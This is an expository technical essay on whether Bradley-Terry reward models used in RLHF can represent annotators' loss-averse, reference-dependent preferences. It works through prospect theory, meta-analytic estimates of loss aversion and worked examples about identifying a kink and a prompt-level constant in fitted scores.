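# Can Bradley-Terry reward models represent loss-averse preferences that depend on a reference point?

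## Pairwise reward models and loss-averse preferences

A reward model is a statistical model that assigns a single number, called a score, to a response to a prompt. Developers fit reward models to human choices and then use them to train language models, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the technique into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. This last step uses human preferences only through the score, so any feature of those preferences that the score cannot represent is lost.

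People tend to judge an outcome against a reference point, the level they take as normal or expected. A shortfall below that level often matters more to them than an equal surplus above it. Psychologists and economists have long studied this pattern, called loss aversion. Annotators, who compare responses to produce training data, may well judge this way too. It is less clear whether a reward model fitted to their choices can reproduce the pattern, since the model gives each response a single number.

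### How comparisons become scores

An annotator typically sees one prompt and two responses to it, and picks the better response. Lambert's *Lecture 8* uses two short poems about an optimistic goldfish as an example. There is no answer key for such a task, but most people find it much easier to say which poem they prefer than to write a better one. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena allows ties. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before fitting. A slight preference and a strong one then look the same in the data, and the strength of a preference shows only in how often annotators choose one kind of response over another.

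The rule that links these choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two responses, and r(x, y) for the score of a response. Then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ is the logistic function, σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). It turns any difference d into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the first response scores 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the model gives the first response a 69% chance of winning. The logarithm of 0.69 divided by 0.31 is 0.8 again. This quantity, the log-odds of the choice, always equals the score difference in a Bradley-Terry model. Only differences matter: scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%.

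Developers fit the scores by minimising a training loss, which for each comparison is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

"Loss" here is the machine-learning term for a measure of error. Some researchers hold that such training losses are themselves loss-averse, but that is separate from loss aversion in annotators. In the example, the training loss is 0.37 if the annotator picks the first response and 1.17 if they pick the second. Each step of fitting pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, with a strength equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice, which is 0.31 after the likely choice and 0.69 after the unlikely one. If 100 annotators judged this pair and 69 picked the first response, the pushes would cancel at a score difference of 0.8. Developers rarely have 100 judgements of one pair, so the neural network that computes r from the text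 of the prompt and the response has to pool evidence from many similar pairs.

The usual justification for summarizing what people want in a single score, as Lambert recounts it, is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1947 theorem that one utility function can represent someone's preferences if they meet a few consistency conditions. Lambert thinks the preferences in RLHF meet essentially none of these conditions, partly because they depend on context and framing, and illustrates the point with the value curve of prospect theory. This is a fair warning, but it does not settle whether a single score can represent loss aversion. The score takes the prompt as an input, so it can already differ between contexts, and it might be able to represent some forms of dependence on a reference point.

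### The value function of prospect theory

Prospect theory is a description of how people choose between risky options, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky first set out in 1979. Its value function v converts the gap z between an outcome and the reference point into a subjective value. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave it this form:

v(z) = z^α for gains (z ≥ 0)

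v(z) = −λ(−z)^β for losses (z < 0)

The number λ (lambda) measures the strength of loss aversion. At λ = 1 a loss hurts as much as an equal gain pleases, and above 1 it hurts more. When the exponents α and β are below 1, each further step away from the reference point matters less than the one before, which is called diminishing sensitivity. Tversky and Kahneman estimated a median exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses and a median λ of 2.25. With these estimates, a $100 gain has a value of about 57.5 and a $100 loss about −129.5. A second $100 of gain adds only about 48.4.

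The function has a kink at the reference point, where its slope changes suddenly. Diminishing sensitivity instead bends the curve gradually on either side. An expected-utility curve over total wealth can also bend gradually, so it is the kink that ties this function to one particular level.

The medians come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each made choices about money in three one-hour sessions. Asked what prize would make them accept an even chance of losing $100, they gave a median answer of $202. Another pair of problems tests the kink more directly. In the first, the students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum. They wanted the prize to rise by $62 to accept the extra $30 of possible loss. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to each of the fixed amounts, so that nobody could lose anything.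 The students now wanted only $29 more at the top for the same $30 of extra downside. The shift mattered because it put every outcome on the same side of zero; if the students had simply disliked spread-out outcomes, it should have made little difference.

### How strong is the evidence for loss aversion?

The figure of 2.25 became a standard input for economic models, though it came from only 25 students. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The estimates vary a good deal. An earlier version, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reported a raw median of 1.69 and cited two previous meta-analyses, which found 1.31 for 19 estimates from gambles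 that mix gains and losses, and 1.49 to 1.73 for 109 estimates from consumers' choices between brands. Some critics doubt the general principle of loss aversion. Yechiam (2019), in *Acceptable losses*, re-examined the early studies and argued that participants overweighted very large losses but often not smaller ones, and that later authors had misreported some of the findings. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, tend to have more impact than gains.

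The pooled estimates make it hard to accept that claim for choices about money, where an average λ above 1 seems well supported. They are much weaker evidence about text, because money was the reward in 154 of the 185 studies that Brown and colleagues counted. A missing point in a chatbot's answer is also a small loss for a paid annotator, and Yechiam finds the evidence for loss aversion weakest when losses are small. A λ of about 2 for judgements of text is therefore an assumption carried over from another field.

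Loss aversion also varies between people. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, measured attitudes to gains and losses in two experiments with 1,524 subjects. About three quarters were loss-averse, and the rest were gain-seeking, meaning that they weighed gains more heavily than losses. If annotators resemble these subjects, the pooled choices used to fit a reward model reflect a mixture of both attitudes.

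### Choices without a gamble

An annotator comparing two texts can read both, so the choice involves no risk. The relevant theory is therefore Tversky and Kahneman's (1991) theory of riskless choice, in which losses and disadvantages relative to a reference level have more impact than gains and advantages, and a change of reference level can reverse a preference. The 1992 theory concerns risky prospects, and its separate part for how people distort probabilities has no role here.

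Options in this theory have several attributes, each with its own reference level. In the form economists use most often, each attribute contributes a gain or a loss, and the contributions are added. For example, one response might have six correct points and a clarity rating of 2, and another four correct points and a clarity rating of 4, with one unit of either attribute counting equally. Someone whose reference levels are four correct points and clarity 2 sees a gain of 2 in each response and has no preference. If the reference levels are instead those of the first response, the second offers a gain of 2 in clarity and a loss of 2 in correct points. At λ = 2.25 these sum to 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, so the person prefers the first. With the same two texts but the second response as the reference, the person prefers the second by the same arithmetic.

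The meta-analytic figures include little evidence on this kind of choice. Brown and colleagues excluded studies that compare what people would pay for an object with what they would accept to give it up, a classic riskless test, because most of those studies did not set out to estimate λ. Brand choice is probably the closest available analogue to text comparison, and its estimates, 1.49 to 1.73, are well below 2.25.

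People may also care about an attribute for its own sake, not only for the gain or loss it represents. Campos-Mercade and colleagues use a model by Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin that adds this ordinary value to gain-loss value. Including ordinary value reduces the asymmetry between gains and losses. If the two parts carry equal weight and λ is 2.25, the total slope is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 below the reference point and 1 + 1 = 2 above it, a ratio of about 1.6. An observed ratio of slopes is therefore not necessarily an estimate of λ.

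### A running example

One simple case will serve for the rest of the discussion. A user asks what to check before buying a used car and expects five correct points in the answer. Let q be the number of correct points in a response minus five. This is a measured attribute, a property of the response with its own scale. The value of a response is

v(q) = q for q ≥ 0

v(q) = 2.25q for q < 0

A response with seven correct points has value 2, one with five has value 0 and one with three has value −4.5. Going from three correct points to five therefore adds more than twice as much value as going from five to seven. The example leaves out diminishing sensitivity and any ordinary value of correct points, so that the kink at q = 0 is the only departure from a straight line. Brown and colleagues list several ways to define λ, such as the value of a one-unit loss relative to a one-unit gain, or the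 slope just below the reference point relative to the slope just above it. For two straight segments, these all give the same number. The example uses λ = 2.25 by convention. With the pooled mean of 1.955, the three-point response would have value −3.91 and the argument would not change.

### Where the reference point could come from

The example simply assumes that the user expects five points and that the annotator judges by the same standard. In real annotation the standard could have at least four sources:

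- The prompt. The user may have written "give me five things to check", or may have asked in a way that makes a certain length of answer normal.
- The other response. An annotator with a seven-point answer on the same screen may see a five-point answer as two points short, whatever the user asked for.
- The response that appears first. The annotator reads one answer, takes it as the standard and judges the second against it. Swapping the order could then change the choice.
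- The annotator's own expectations, which may come from the labelling instructions, from the previous fifty answers or from knowing a lot about cars.

Research on loss aversion gives only partial guidance on which of these to expect. Most estimates of λ rest on an assumed reference point. About three quarters of those that Brown and colleagues classified set it at zero, and only 3.4% used expectations. Campos-Mercade and colleagues tested expectations directly. In one of their experiments, subjects chose how many lines of blurry Greek text to transcribe, knowing that they had a 50% chance of earning $0.20 a line. Otherwise they would get a fixed sum, which was either very likely to be $20 or very likely to be nothing. The fixed sum should not affect effort unless expected earnings shift the reference point. On average, subjects with stronger loss aversion responded more to the change in the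 likely sum, as expected if they do, though the researchers also found deviations from the model and suspect that other influences were at work. Higgins and Liberman (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion: Paying Attention to Reference Points*, suggest that people may use more than one reference point at once, so an annotator could combine several of the four.

Whether one Bradley-Terry score can represent loss-averse preferences depends on where the reference point comes from, because the score r(x, y) takes only the prompt and the response as inputs. The score can depend on a number that the user wrote into the prompt, but not on the competing response or the order on the screen. An annotator's private expectations are a hidden reference point because they affect the choice but the reward model has no access to them.

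## When the prompt fixes the reference point

The simplest case is a prompt that states the standard. Suppose the user with the used car writes "give me five things to check". Every annotator sees the number five, and the reward model receives it as part of its input. If annotators take five correct points as their reference point, a Bradley-Terry score can represent their loss aversion exactly. The proof relies on assumptions about why annotators disagree, some of which are open to doubt.

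### Log-odds have to add

Write P(a, b) for the probability that annotators prefer response a to response b, and logit P(a, b) for its log-odds, which in a Bradley-Terry model equal r(a) − r(b). Take a third response c to the same prompt and add two of these differences:

logit P(a, b) + logit P(b, c) = [r(a) − r(b)] + [r(b) − r(c)] = r(a) − r(c) = logit P(a, c).

The score of b cancels, so the log-odds of a over c must equal the log-odds of a over b plus the log-odds of b over c. The same holds for longer chains.

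Bradley-Terry requires more than a consistent ranking. The log-odds of preferring a to b and b to c must also sum to the log-odds of preferring a to c. Suppose annotators prefer a to b 73% of the time, b to c 90% of the time and a to c 91% of the time. These preferences consistently rank a above b and b above c, and the pair furthest apart has the highest percentage. But the log-odds for the first two pairs are about 1.0 and 2.2, which sum to 3.2, while 91% corresponds to only 2.3. For Bradley-Terry to hold given the first two percentages, annotators would have to prefer a to c about 96% of the time.

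Any choice probabilities that meet the demand also have a score. Suppose that every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, that it does not matter which response appears first, and that the log-odds add along every chain. Pick any response o as a baseline and define r(a) = logit P(a, o). Reversing a comparison flips the sign of its log-odds, so

r(a) − r(b) = logit P(a, o) − logit P(b, o) = logit P(a, o) + logit P(o, b) = logit P(a, b).

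These scores therefore reproduce every choice probability. A different baseline would only add the same constant to every score. The argument works only if every probability is strictly between 0 and 1, because a response that always wins has infinite log-odds.

Economists often state the condition for menus of any size. Lee (2024), in the lecture slides *Ch.3 More Models and Properties*, gives the standard theorem that choices follow a logit model, the extension of Bradley-Terry to more than two options, exactly when every option has a nonzero chance of being chosen and the ratio between two options' probabilities does not depend on what else is on the menu. With only two answers, nothing else is on the menu, so the ratio condition rules nothing out. Bradley-Terry restricts pairwise data by requiring log-odds to be additive, and a reference point that moves with the competing answer can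 violate that requirement.

### A score with a kink

So far q has stood for the number of correct points minus five. To let the standard vary between prompts, write n(x, y) for the number of correct points in response y and ρ(x) for the number that prompt x leads people to expect, so that q = n(x, y) − ρ(x). The score is then the value function itself:

r(x, y) = v(n(x, y) − ρ(x)).

If annotators choose between these values with logistic noise, the prompt that asks for five points gives the following probabilities.

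| Correct points in the two answers | Difference in score | Probability that annotators prefer the first |
|---|---|---|
| Six and five | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.731 |
| Five and four | 0 − (−2.25) = 2.25 | 0.905 |
| Six and four | 1 − (−2.25) = 3.25 | 0.963 |

The log-odds add, since 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, even though a missing point counts for more than twice as much as an extra one. They would also add without loss aversion, when both one-point steps would have a probability of 0.731 and the two-point step 0.881.

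The argument doesn't depend on the shape of v. It would still hold with diminishing sensitivity, an ordinary value for each correct point or a λ below 1, because each response would still get one number given its prompt. The gap between the scores of the same two answers can also change with the prompt. If the user asks for three things to check, an answer with four correct points beats one with three 73% of the time. If the user asks for five, both answers fall short, and the probability rises to 90%.

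A neural network can easily compute such a score. The value function in the example equals v(q) = q − 1.25 × max(0, −q), and many networks contain units that compute this kind of maximum. Determining how many points are correct and how many the user wanted is harder. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, study networks that turn an embedding, a list of numbers summarizing the prompt and response, into a score. They prove that with enough comparisons the fitted score approaches the true one, up to an added constant, if the true score is a reasonably smooth function of the embedding. The convergence rate they guarantee is slower for less smooth functions, so a kink is probably harder to learn than a gentle bend. More data will not help if the embedding does not record that the user asked for five points.

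### The kink is a relation to a measured attribute

Answers with seven, six, five, four and three correct points have scores of 2, 1, 0, −2.25 and −4.5. These scores alone don't show that the annotator is loss-averse, because they could also come from someone who weighs gains and losses equally and is judging five answers of uneven quality. The zero doesn't identify the reference point either, since only differences between scores matter. The kink is visible only when the scores are plotted against the number of correct points, where the slope changes from 2.25 below five to 1 above it.

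The choice of attribute therefore matters, though its units matter less. Suppose completeness were measured on a continuous scale, then replaced by its logarithm. The curve would bend differently on both sides of the reference point, but the slopes just below and just above it would change by the same factor, so their ratio would still be 2.25. Any smooth rescaling preserves this ratio. A scale whose own slope jumps at the reference point of five could hide the kink or create one. For example, if a grading rubric deducts two marks for each missing point and awards one for each extra point, scores plotted against those marks would look almost straight.

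### Disagreement carries the information about size

If annotators always picked the answer with more correct points, six would beat five and five would beat four every time. Scores of 1, 0 and −2.25 would fit those choices, but so would 1, 0 and −1, or 1, 0 and −100. Dividing losses by 2.25 and leaving gains alone turns the kinked score into a straight line without changing any choice. The only evidence that the step from four to five is larger than the step from five to six is how often annotators go against the ranking. In the example, they pick five over six 27% of the time and four over five about 10% of the time.

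Sun and colleagues describe an annotator's ability by a number that multiplies every score difference. At zero the annotator chooses at random, and as the number grows without limit, the chance of picking the better answer approaches one. Well before that limit, the annotator's choices give little information about the size of the score differences. If the multiplier is 5, the less complete answer wins about once in 150 comparisons of six and five, and about once in 77,000 comparisons of five and four. A thousand judgements of each pair would probably contain about seven such wins for the first pair and none for the second. These counts suggest that the step between four and five is larger than the step between five and six, but give little idea of how much larger. Careful annotators therefore make λ harder to measure, although they are an advantage for most purposes.

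Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because an increasing transformation of the score leaves the best response in first place. Their alternative to Bradley-Terry fits an ordinary classifier to "preferred" and "not preferred" labels and does not aim to estimate choice probabilities accurately. If a developer uses the score to pick the best of several finished answers, a correct ranking is enough, and it doesn't matter whether the score has kept the kink.

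The kink can make a difference when training raises a language model's average score. Suppose one language model always gives five correct points and another gives seven or three with equal probability. Under the kinked score, the first averages 0 and the second averages (2 − 4.5)/2 = −1.25. Under the straightened score, both average 0, although the two scores rank all individual answers identically. A language model that could produce seven correct points at will should do so under either score, but if it cannot control how well it answers, it faces something closer to a gamble, and the size of the lower step, between three and five points, affects which behaviour training favours.

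Perfectly consistent annotators could still reveal the kink through trade-offs with another attribute. Suppose each unit of clarity adds 1 to the value of an answer. An annotator would then accept one more unit of clarity in exchange for dropping from six correct points to five, but would want 2.25 more units to drop from five to four. Detecting this difference requires only enough pairs to find where the annotator switches from one answer to the other. This assumes that the value of clarity has a constant slope over that range. When answers differ in only one attribute, there are no trade-offs to measure, so only noise in the annotators' choices can reveal the kink.

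### Which assumptions does a loss-averse annotator break?

Since the noise carries so much of the information, it matters where the noise comes from. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model from three assumptions:

- Each response to a prompt has a fixed true value, r(x, y).
- Each annotator adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The same annotator would always make the same choice, so the randomness comes from which annotator happens to judge the pair.
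- The difference between an annotator's biases towards the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, whatever the prompt and the responses.

The first response wins when its advantage in true value exceeds the difference in bias against it. If that difference follows a logistic distribution, the probability of this is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), which is the Bradley-Terry rule. Sun and colleagues explain how the bias differences between three responses can all be logistic. The difference between a and c is the sum of the differences between a and b and between b and c. The sum of two independent logistic variables is not logistic, but these two differences are not independent because they share the bias towards b. If the bias towards each response follows its own Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, all the differences are logistic. They also note that letting each annotator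 be inconsistent from one occasion to the next can give the same model.

If the prompt sets a loss-averse annotator's reference point, each response still has a fixed value for that prompt, because v(n(x, y) − ρ(x)) depends only on the prompt and the response. Annotators also still pick the response with the higher total of value and noise. The assumption most likely to fail is that the noise has the same distribution for every pair.

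It could fail if annotators judge shortfalls more reliably than extras. Suppose annotators have no loss aversion and value each correct point at 1. When the user asks for five points, they easily notice a missing point but often overlook a sixth, so the noise in their comparisons is 2.25 times smaller when both answers have five points or fewer. They would then prefer six points to five with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and five to four with probability σ(2.25) = 0.905, exactly as loss-averse annotators would.

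Comparing six points with four may or may not distinguish the two explanations. If the noise in this comparison is as large as it is for gains, the probability is σ(2) = 0.881, and the log-odds do not add. If the precision of the judgement, the inverse of the size of the noise, is halfway between its values for gains and losses, the log-odds are 2 × 1.625 = 3.25. All three probabilities then match those of the loss-averse annotators, and repeating the comparisons would not distinguish the explanations. This does not matter for predicting choices, because the same score works in both cases, but it matters to anyone who wants to interpret the fitted slope ratio of 2.25 as a measure of how much people mind a loss.

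The assumption also fails if annotators differ in how loss-averse they are. A higher λ strengthens an annotator's bias against answers below the reference point without changing their bias towards answers above it, so this source of disagreement exists only for losses. Suppose that three quarters of annotators have λ = 2.75 and that a quarter are gain-seeking, roughly the share that Campos-Mercade and colleagues found, with λ = 0.75. The average λ is then 2.25. If each annotator chooses with logistic noise, together they prefer five points to four 87.5% of the time. The log-odds of that are 1.94, so the fitted kink would be weaker than the average annotator's. The log-odds would also no longer add exactly. Annotators would prefer six points to four 94.6% of the time, rather than the 95.0% that additivity requires, but a difference this small could be detected in few datasets.

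The noise could also be the same everywhere but not logistic. Sun and colleagues consider a normal distribution, which gives a Thurstonian model. If differences in value of 1 and 2.25 came with standard normal noise, the choice probabilities would be 0.841 and 0.988. Someone who fitted Bradley-Terry to those two pairs would get score differences of 1.67 and 4.39 and conclude that λ is about 2.6. The comparison of six points with four would reveal the mistake, because its log-odds would be about 7.5 and the fitted scores require 6.1.

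In principle, recovering λ does not require logistic noise. Lee presents a theorem by the economist Gérard Debreu for any model in which the probability of a choice is an increasing function of the difference in value. If the options are varied enough to produce every intermediate probability, the choices determine the values up to multiplication by a positive constant and addition of another constant. Neither operation changes the ratio of two slopes. A researcher could therefore estimate the shape of the noise along with the values and still recover λ, as long as the same noise curve applies to gains and losses. The theorem does not strictly apply to the running example, because whole numbers of correct points produce only a few distinct probabilities. Applying it would require a finer measure of quality.

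### Loss aversion in records of purchases

Marketing researchers Hardie, Johnson and Fader (1993) fitted this kind of model to scanner data, which are records of what shoppers bought, in *Modeling Loss Aversion and Reference Dependence Effects on Brand Choice*. They built on Tversky and Kahneman's theory of riskless choice. A standard logit model scores each brand by its attributes, while theirs scored each brand by its gains and losses relative to a reference brand, with separate coefficients for gains and losses. The coefficients showed significant loss aversion, and the model fitted the purchases better than a standard logit model in both the estimation and forecast periods.

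The forecast result is more persuasive, because extra coefficients almost always improve the fit to the data used to estimate them. The comparison with a standard logit model is also nearly a direct test of the asymmetry between gains and losses. If their coefficients were equal, the reference level would subtract the same amount from every brand's score and drop out, leaving the standard logit model.

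This is good evidence that a logit model can represent loss aversion in practice when the reference point is an input. Hardie, Johnson and Fader supplied the reference brand themselves, whereas a reward model has to get the equivalent information from the prompt. That is realistic for "give me five things to check" but less so for a vague request. *A Meta-analysis of Loss Aversion in Product Choice* (Neumann and Böckenholt, 2014) pooled 33 studies that used logit and related models, and also found loss aversion, though it varied substantially across research contexts. The range for brand choice given earlier comes from this meta-analysis.

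Some of that loss aversion may not be real. Bell and Lattin (2000), in *Looking for Loss Aversion in Scanner Panel Data*, argue that differences in shoppers' price sensitivity can distort the estimates. Suppose no shopper is loss-averse, but price-sensitive shoppers are used to cheap brands and other shoppers to expensive ones. The price-sensitive shoppers will mostly see prices above their reference point and react strongly, while the others will mostly see prices below theirs and react weakly. A model that gives all shoppers the same coefficients will then find a stronger response to losses than to gains.

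The same thing could happen in annotation. If strict annotators mostly receive prompts whose answers fall short of the request, and lenient annotators mostly receive prompts whose answers exceed it, their pooled choices will show a kink that no individual annotator's choices show. Developers could remove this distortion by assigning annotators to prompts at random.

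## What comparisons within one prompt reveal about the reference point

Most prompts do not state a standard as plainly as "give me five things to check". If the user only asks what to check before buying a used car, a researcher has to infer the annotators' expectations from their choices. With enough choices between answers to the same prompt, the researcher can locate a kink but cannot tell which score represents a neutral outcome.

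### One free constant per prompt

Let h(x) be any number that depends on the prompt but not on the response, and add it to every score:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + h(x).

Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the score differences unchanged, so every choice probability within the prompt also stays the same. This change is a prompt-level shift, and its size can differ from one prompt to the next. In the running example, a shift of −3 changes the scores for answers with seven, six, five, four and three correct points to −1, −2, −3, −5.25 and −7.5. All five scores are now negative, although the answers with seven and six points exceed the user's expectations. The answer with six points is still preferred to the one with five 73% of the time.

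Nothing else is free as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds, since the choice probabilities determine every score difference within the prompt.

### The same choices, a different amount of value

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for training language models on single answers labelled desirable or undesirable. It also proves that, for any bounded score function, some prompt-level shift changes how much value people get from the answers but leaves all the Bradley-Terry probabilities and the optimal language model unchanged.

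"Optimal" refers to the usual RLHF objective, which is the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The language model that does best on this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where π₀ is the starting model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty. A shift multiplies this expression by exp(h(x)/β) for every answer to x. Since the probabilities must sum to one, the factor cancels.

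The shift changes human value because the theorem assumes that people judge an answer against the average score of answers to all prompts. The value of an answer is σ(r(x, y) − average). Suppose the used-car question makes up one tenth of all prompts and the scores of its answers all fall by 2. The overall average falls by 0.2, so used-car answers lose 1.8 relative to the average and all other answers gain 0.2. A used-car answer that was 1 above the average is now 0.8 below it, so its value falls from σ(1) = 0.731 to σ(−0.8) = 0.310. The value of an answer to another prompt that scored at the average rises from 0.5 to 0.550.

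Such a shift can change which language model has the higher average value. Suppose one model always gives the used-car answer that scored 1 above the average before the shift, while another is equally likely to give an answer that scored 2 above the average or one exactly at it. Their average values are 0.731 and 0.690 before the shift, and 0.310 and 0.346 after it. The less predictable model now has the higher average, although both sets of scores fit the annotators' choices equally well.

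The result depends heavily on the theorem's reference point. If people judged each answer against the average answer to the same prompt, a shift would move the answer and the reference point together, and the answer's value would not change. The same would happen if the data contained only one prompt. The logistic curve matters less, since the shift would also change the output of any other strictly increasing value function. The curve has no kink and treats gains and losses equally, since σ(1) is 0.231 above σ(0) and σ(−1) is 0.231 below it. The theorem therefore concerns the level of the scores and would hold even for people with no loss aversion.

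Ethayarajh and colleagues correctly conclude that making the observed preferences as likely as possible does not necessarily maximize human utility. But a developer who uses the score itself in the usual objective gets the same optimal language model even if all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount. The missing level of the scores matters if the developer applies a further value curve to them or wants to know whether the best available answer is any good.

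### The zero, the kink and the ratio

In the theorem, the reference point is a score, so adding a constant to the scores can turn a gain into a loss. In the running example, the reference point is five correct points, and adding a constant to the scores does not move it. The score still changes by 2.25 per point below five and by 1 per point above, so a researcher with enough comparisons on both sides of five can locate the kink without knowing h(x).

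The ratio λ is equally safe, because neither a shift nor a change of scale affects the ratio of the two slopes.

Choices within one prompt can show the researcher where the kink is, but they fit any choice of zero equally well, so the zero has to come from theory. The researcher could place it at the kink by subtracting the score of a five-point answer from every score. This is a reasonable convention if value consists only of gains and losses, because prospect theory gives an outcome at the reference point a value of zero. It is less reasonable if correct points also have value apart from gains and losses. Eight correct points for someone who expected eight may then be worth more than two for someone who expected two, and setting both to zero would hide the difference.

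Interpreting the kink as a reference point also requires an assumption about what causes it. If a used car has only five important things to check and the rest are trivial, the slope will change at five even if the annotators have no expectations.

### How little one pair shows

Locating a kink takes far more data per prompt than developers usually collect. Sun and colleagues note that each response typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons. In the Chatbot Arena data they cite, by contrast, 130 language models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model.

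Suppose a prompt has two answers, one with three correct points and the other with only one. The annotator has λ = 2.25, but the researcher does not know how many correct points the annotator expected. The table shows the score gap for three possible expectations. The last column shows the value per point that would produce the same gap for someone who weighs gains and losses equally.

| Correct points expected | Score gap | Probability of choosing the three-point answer | Value per point without loss aversion |
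|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0.881 | 1 |
| Two | 1 − (−2.25) = 3.25 | 0.963 | 1.625 |
| Three | 0 − (−4.5) = 4.5 | 0.989 | 2.25 |

A high expectation and a strong taste for completeness have the same effect on this pair, so we could not tell them apart even if we measured the probability exactly. Knowing the annotator's λ and value per point would help, but a gap of 4.5 would still fit any expectation of three points or more, because both answers would then be at or below the reference point.

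In practice the researcher sees a single choice, not its probability. If the annotator picks the three-point answer, as all the explanations predict, that choice favours an expectation of three over an expectation of one by 0.989 to 0.881, or about 1.1 to 1. The opposite choice would favour an expectation of one by about 11 to 1, but it would be rare.

### More answers, or more prompts

Three answers to one prompt are still too few to locate the reference point. Suppose the answers have three, five and seven correct points, and the score gaps estimated from many judgements are 4.5 between the first two answers and 2 between the last two. These gaps fit a reference point at five with λ = 2.25, where the fourth and fifth points add 2.25 each and each later point adds 1. They also fit a reference point at four with λ = 3.5, where the fourth point adds 3.5 and each later point adds 1.

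Four answers can be enough if two lie on each side of the kink. With three, four, six and seven correct points, the gaps in the running example are 2.25, 3.25 and 1. The two outer gaps give the slopes, and the middle one gives the position k of the kink:

2.25(k − 4) + 1(6 − k) = 3.25, so k = 5.

This calculation assumes that the value function is two straight lines that meet somewhere between four and six points. A gradual curve could produce the same three gaps, so checking the assumption would require more answers.

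Developers can instead pool comparisons from many prompts that each have only one pair of responses. One prompt that asks for five points might have responses with seven and six points, and another that also asks for five might have responses with four and three. The constants h(x) cancel because each comparison is between responses to the same prompt. But developers have to assume that a correct point is worth the same in both prompts, that annotators are equally consistent in both, and that each prompt's reference point is known or can be estimated from its text.

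The assumption of equal worth could easily fail. Suppose nobody is loss-averse, but a correct point in a medical answer is worth 2.25 times as much as one in an answer about films. If medical answers usually fall short of the requested number and film answers usually exceed it, the pooled data will yield a λ of 2.25. This is Bell and Lattin's objection to the scanner data, applied to differences between prompts instead of differences between shoppers.

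Annotators who see the same prompt may still have different reference points. A mechanic may expect eight things to check and a first-time buyer three. Between three and eight points, each additional point raises the value by 1 for the buyer and by 2.25 for the mechanic, and neither value function has a kink at five. The term h(x) cancels when one reward is subtracted from another for the same prompt, whether or not the annotators share a reference point.

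### Why a trained network has levels anyway

A fitted reward model still has to give every answer some number. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, describes the usual design. A language model processes the prompt and the response, and a small linear layer turns its final internal state, a list of numbers f(x, y), into one score:

r(x, y) = w · f(x, y) + b.

The constant b cancels out of every score difference, so the training loss does not depend on it. Training leaves b at its starting value unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, changes it. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) omits b for this reason.

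Omitting b does not fix the overall level of the scores for each prompt. Suppose f(x, y) is the sum of a part g(x) that depends only on the prompt and a part k(x, y) that also depends on the response. The score then contains the term w · g(x), which is the same for all answers to x and cancels just as b does. This term can still change during fitting, because adjusting w to reproduce the score differences also changes w · g(x). Its final value depends on the language model's earlier training, the starting weights and any penalties. Two networks with identical choice probabilities could therefore score the same five-point answer differently, one at 3 and the other at −1.

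These levels may still carry information. A network that has learned from many prompts that factual errors lower the score will probably give low scores to every answer in a set full of errors. This is a sensible generalization, but adding 5 to all those scores would fit the choices equally well. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the zero level of a reward model "arbitrary for each prompt". It recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, its calibration and its effects in use, and advises against interpreting the raw score as an absolute utility.

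### Comparing answers to different prompts

Annotators could tie the levels together by comparing an answer to one prompt with an answer to another. A prompt-level shift would change the log-odds of that choice by h(x₁) − h(x₂), so the choice is evidence about the difference between the two constants. With 1,000 prompts, 999 pairings that connect them all would leave a single unknown constant for the whole dataset, if annotators judged each pairing many times. The remaining constant would not affect value in the KTO theorem, because the overall average would move with it. But it would still be unclear which answers fell short of expectations.

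Sun and colleagues tested cross-prompt comparisons with simulated annotators, using six language models and two main sets of prompts, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. For each main experiment, they generated 40,000 noisy judgements from an existing "golden" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They then used each newly trained reward model to select the best of 500 answers to every test prompt, and scored the selected answers with the golden model. Answers selected by reward models trained on random cross-prompt pairs scored higher than those selected by models trained on same-prompt pairs.

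Cross-prompt pairs had a larger advantage when the same-prompt answers differed less. When the researchers paired the two middle-ranked answers out of ten, same-prompt training often produced a reward model that brought no improvement, and cross-prompt pairs helped substantially. When they paired the best answer with the worst, the advantage shrank. Randomly drawn pairs had score gaps similar to the middle-ranked pairs, so ordinary datasets probably also contain many pairs whose answers are hard to tell apart.

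They argue that this happens because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes when comparing them. In a simplified case where quality is normally distributed, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and would label 77.8% correctly if the spread in quality doubled.

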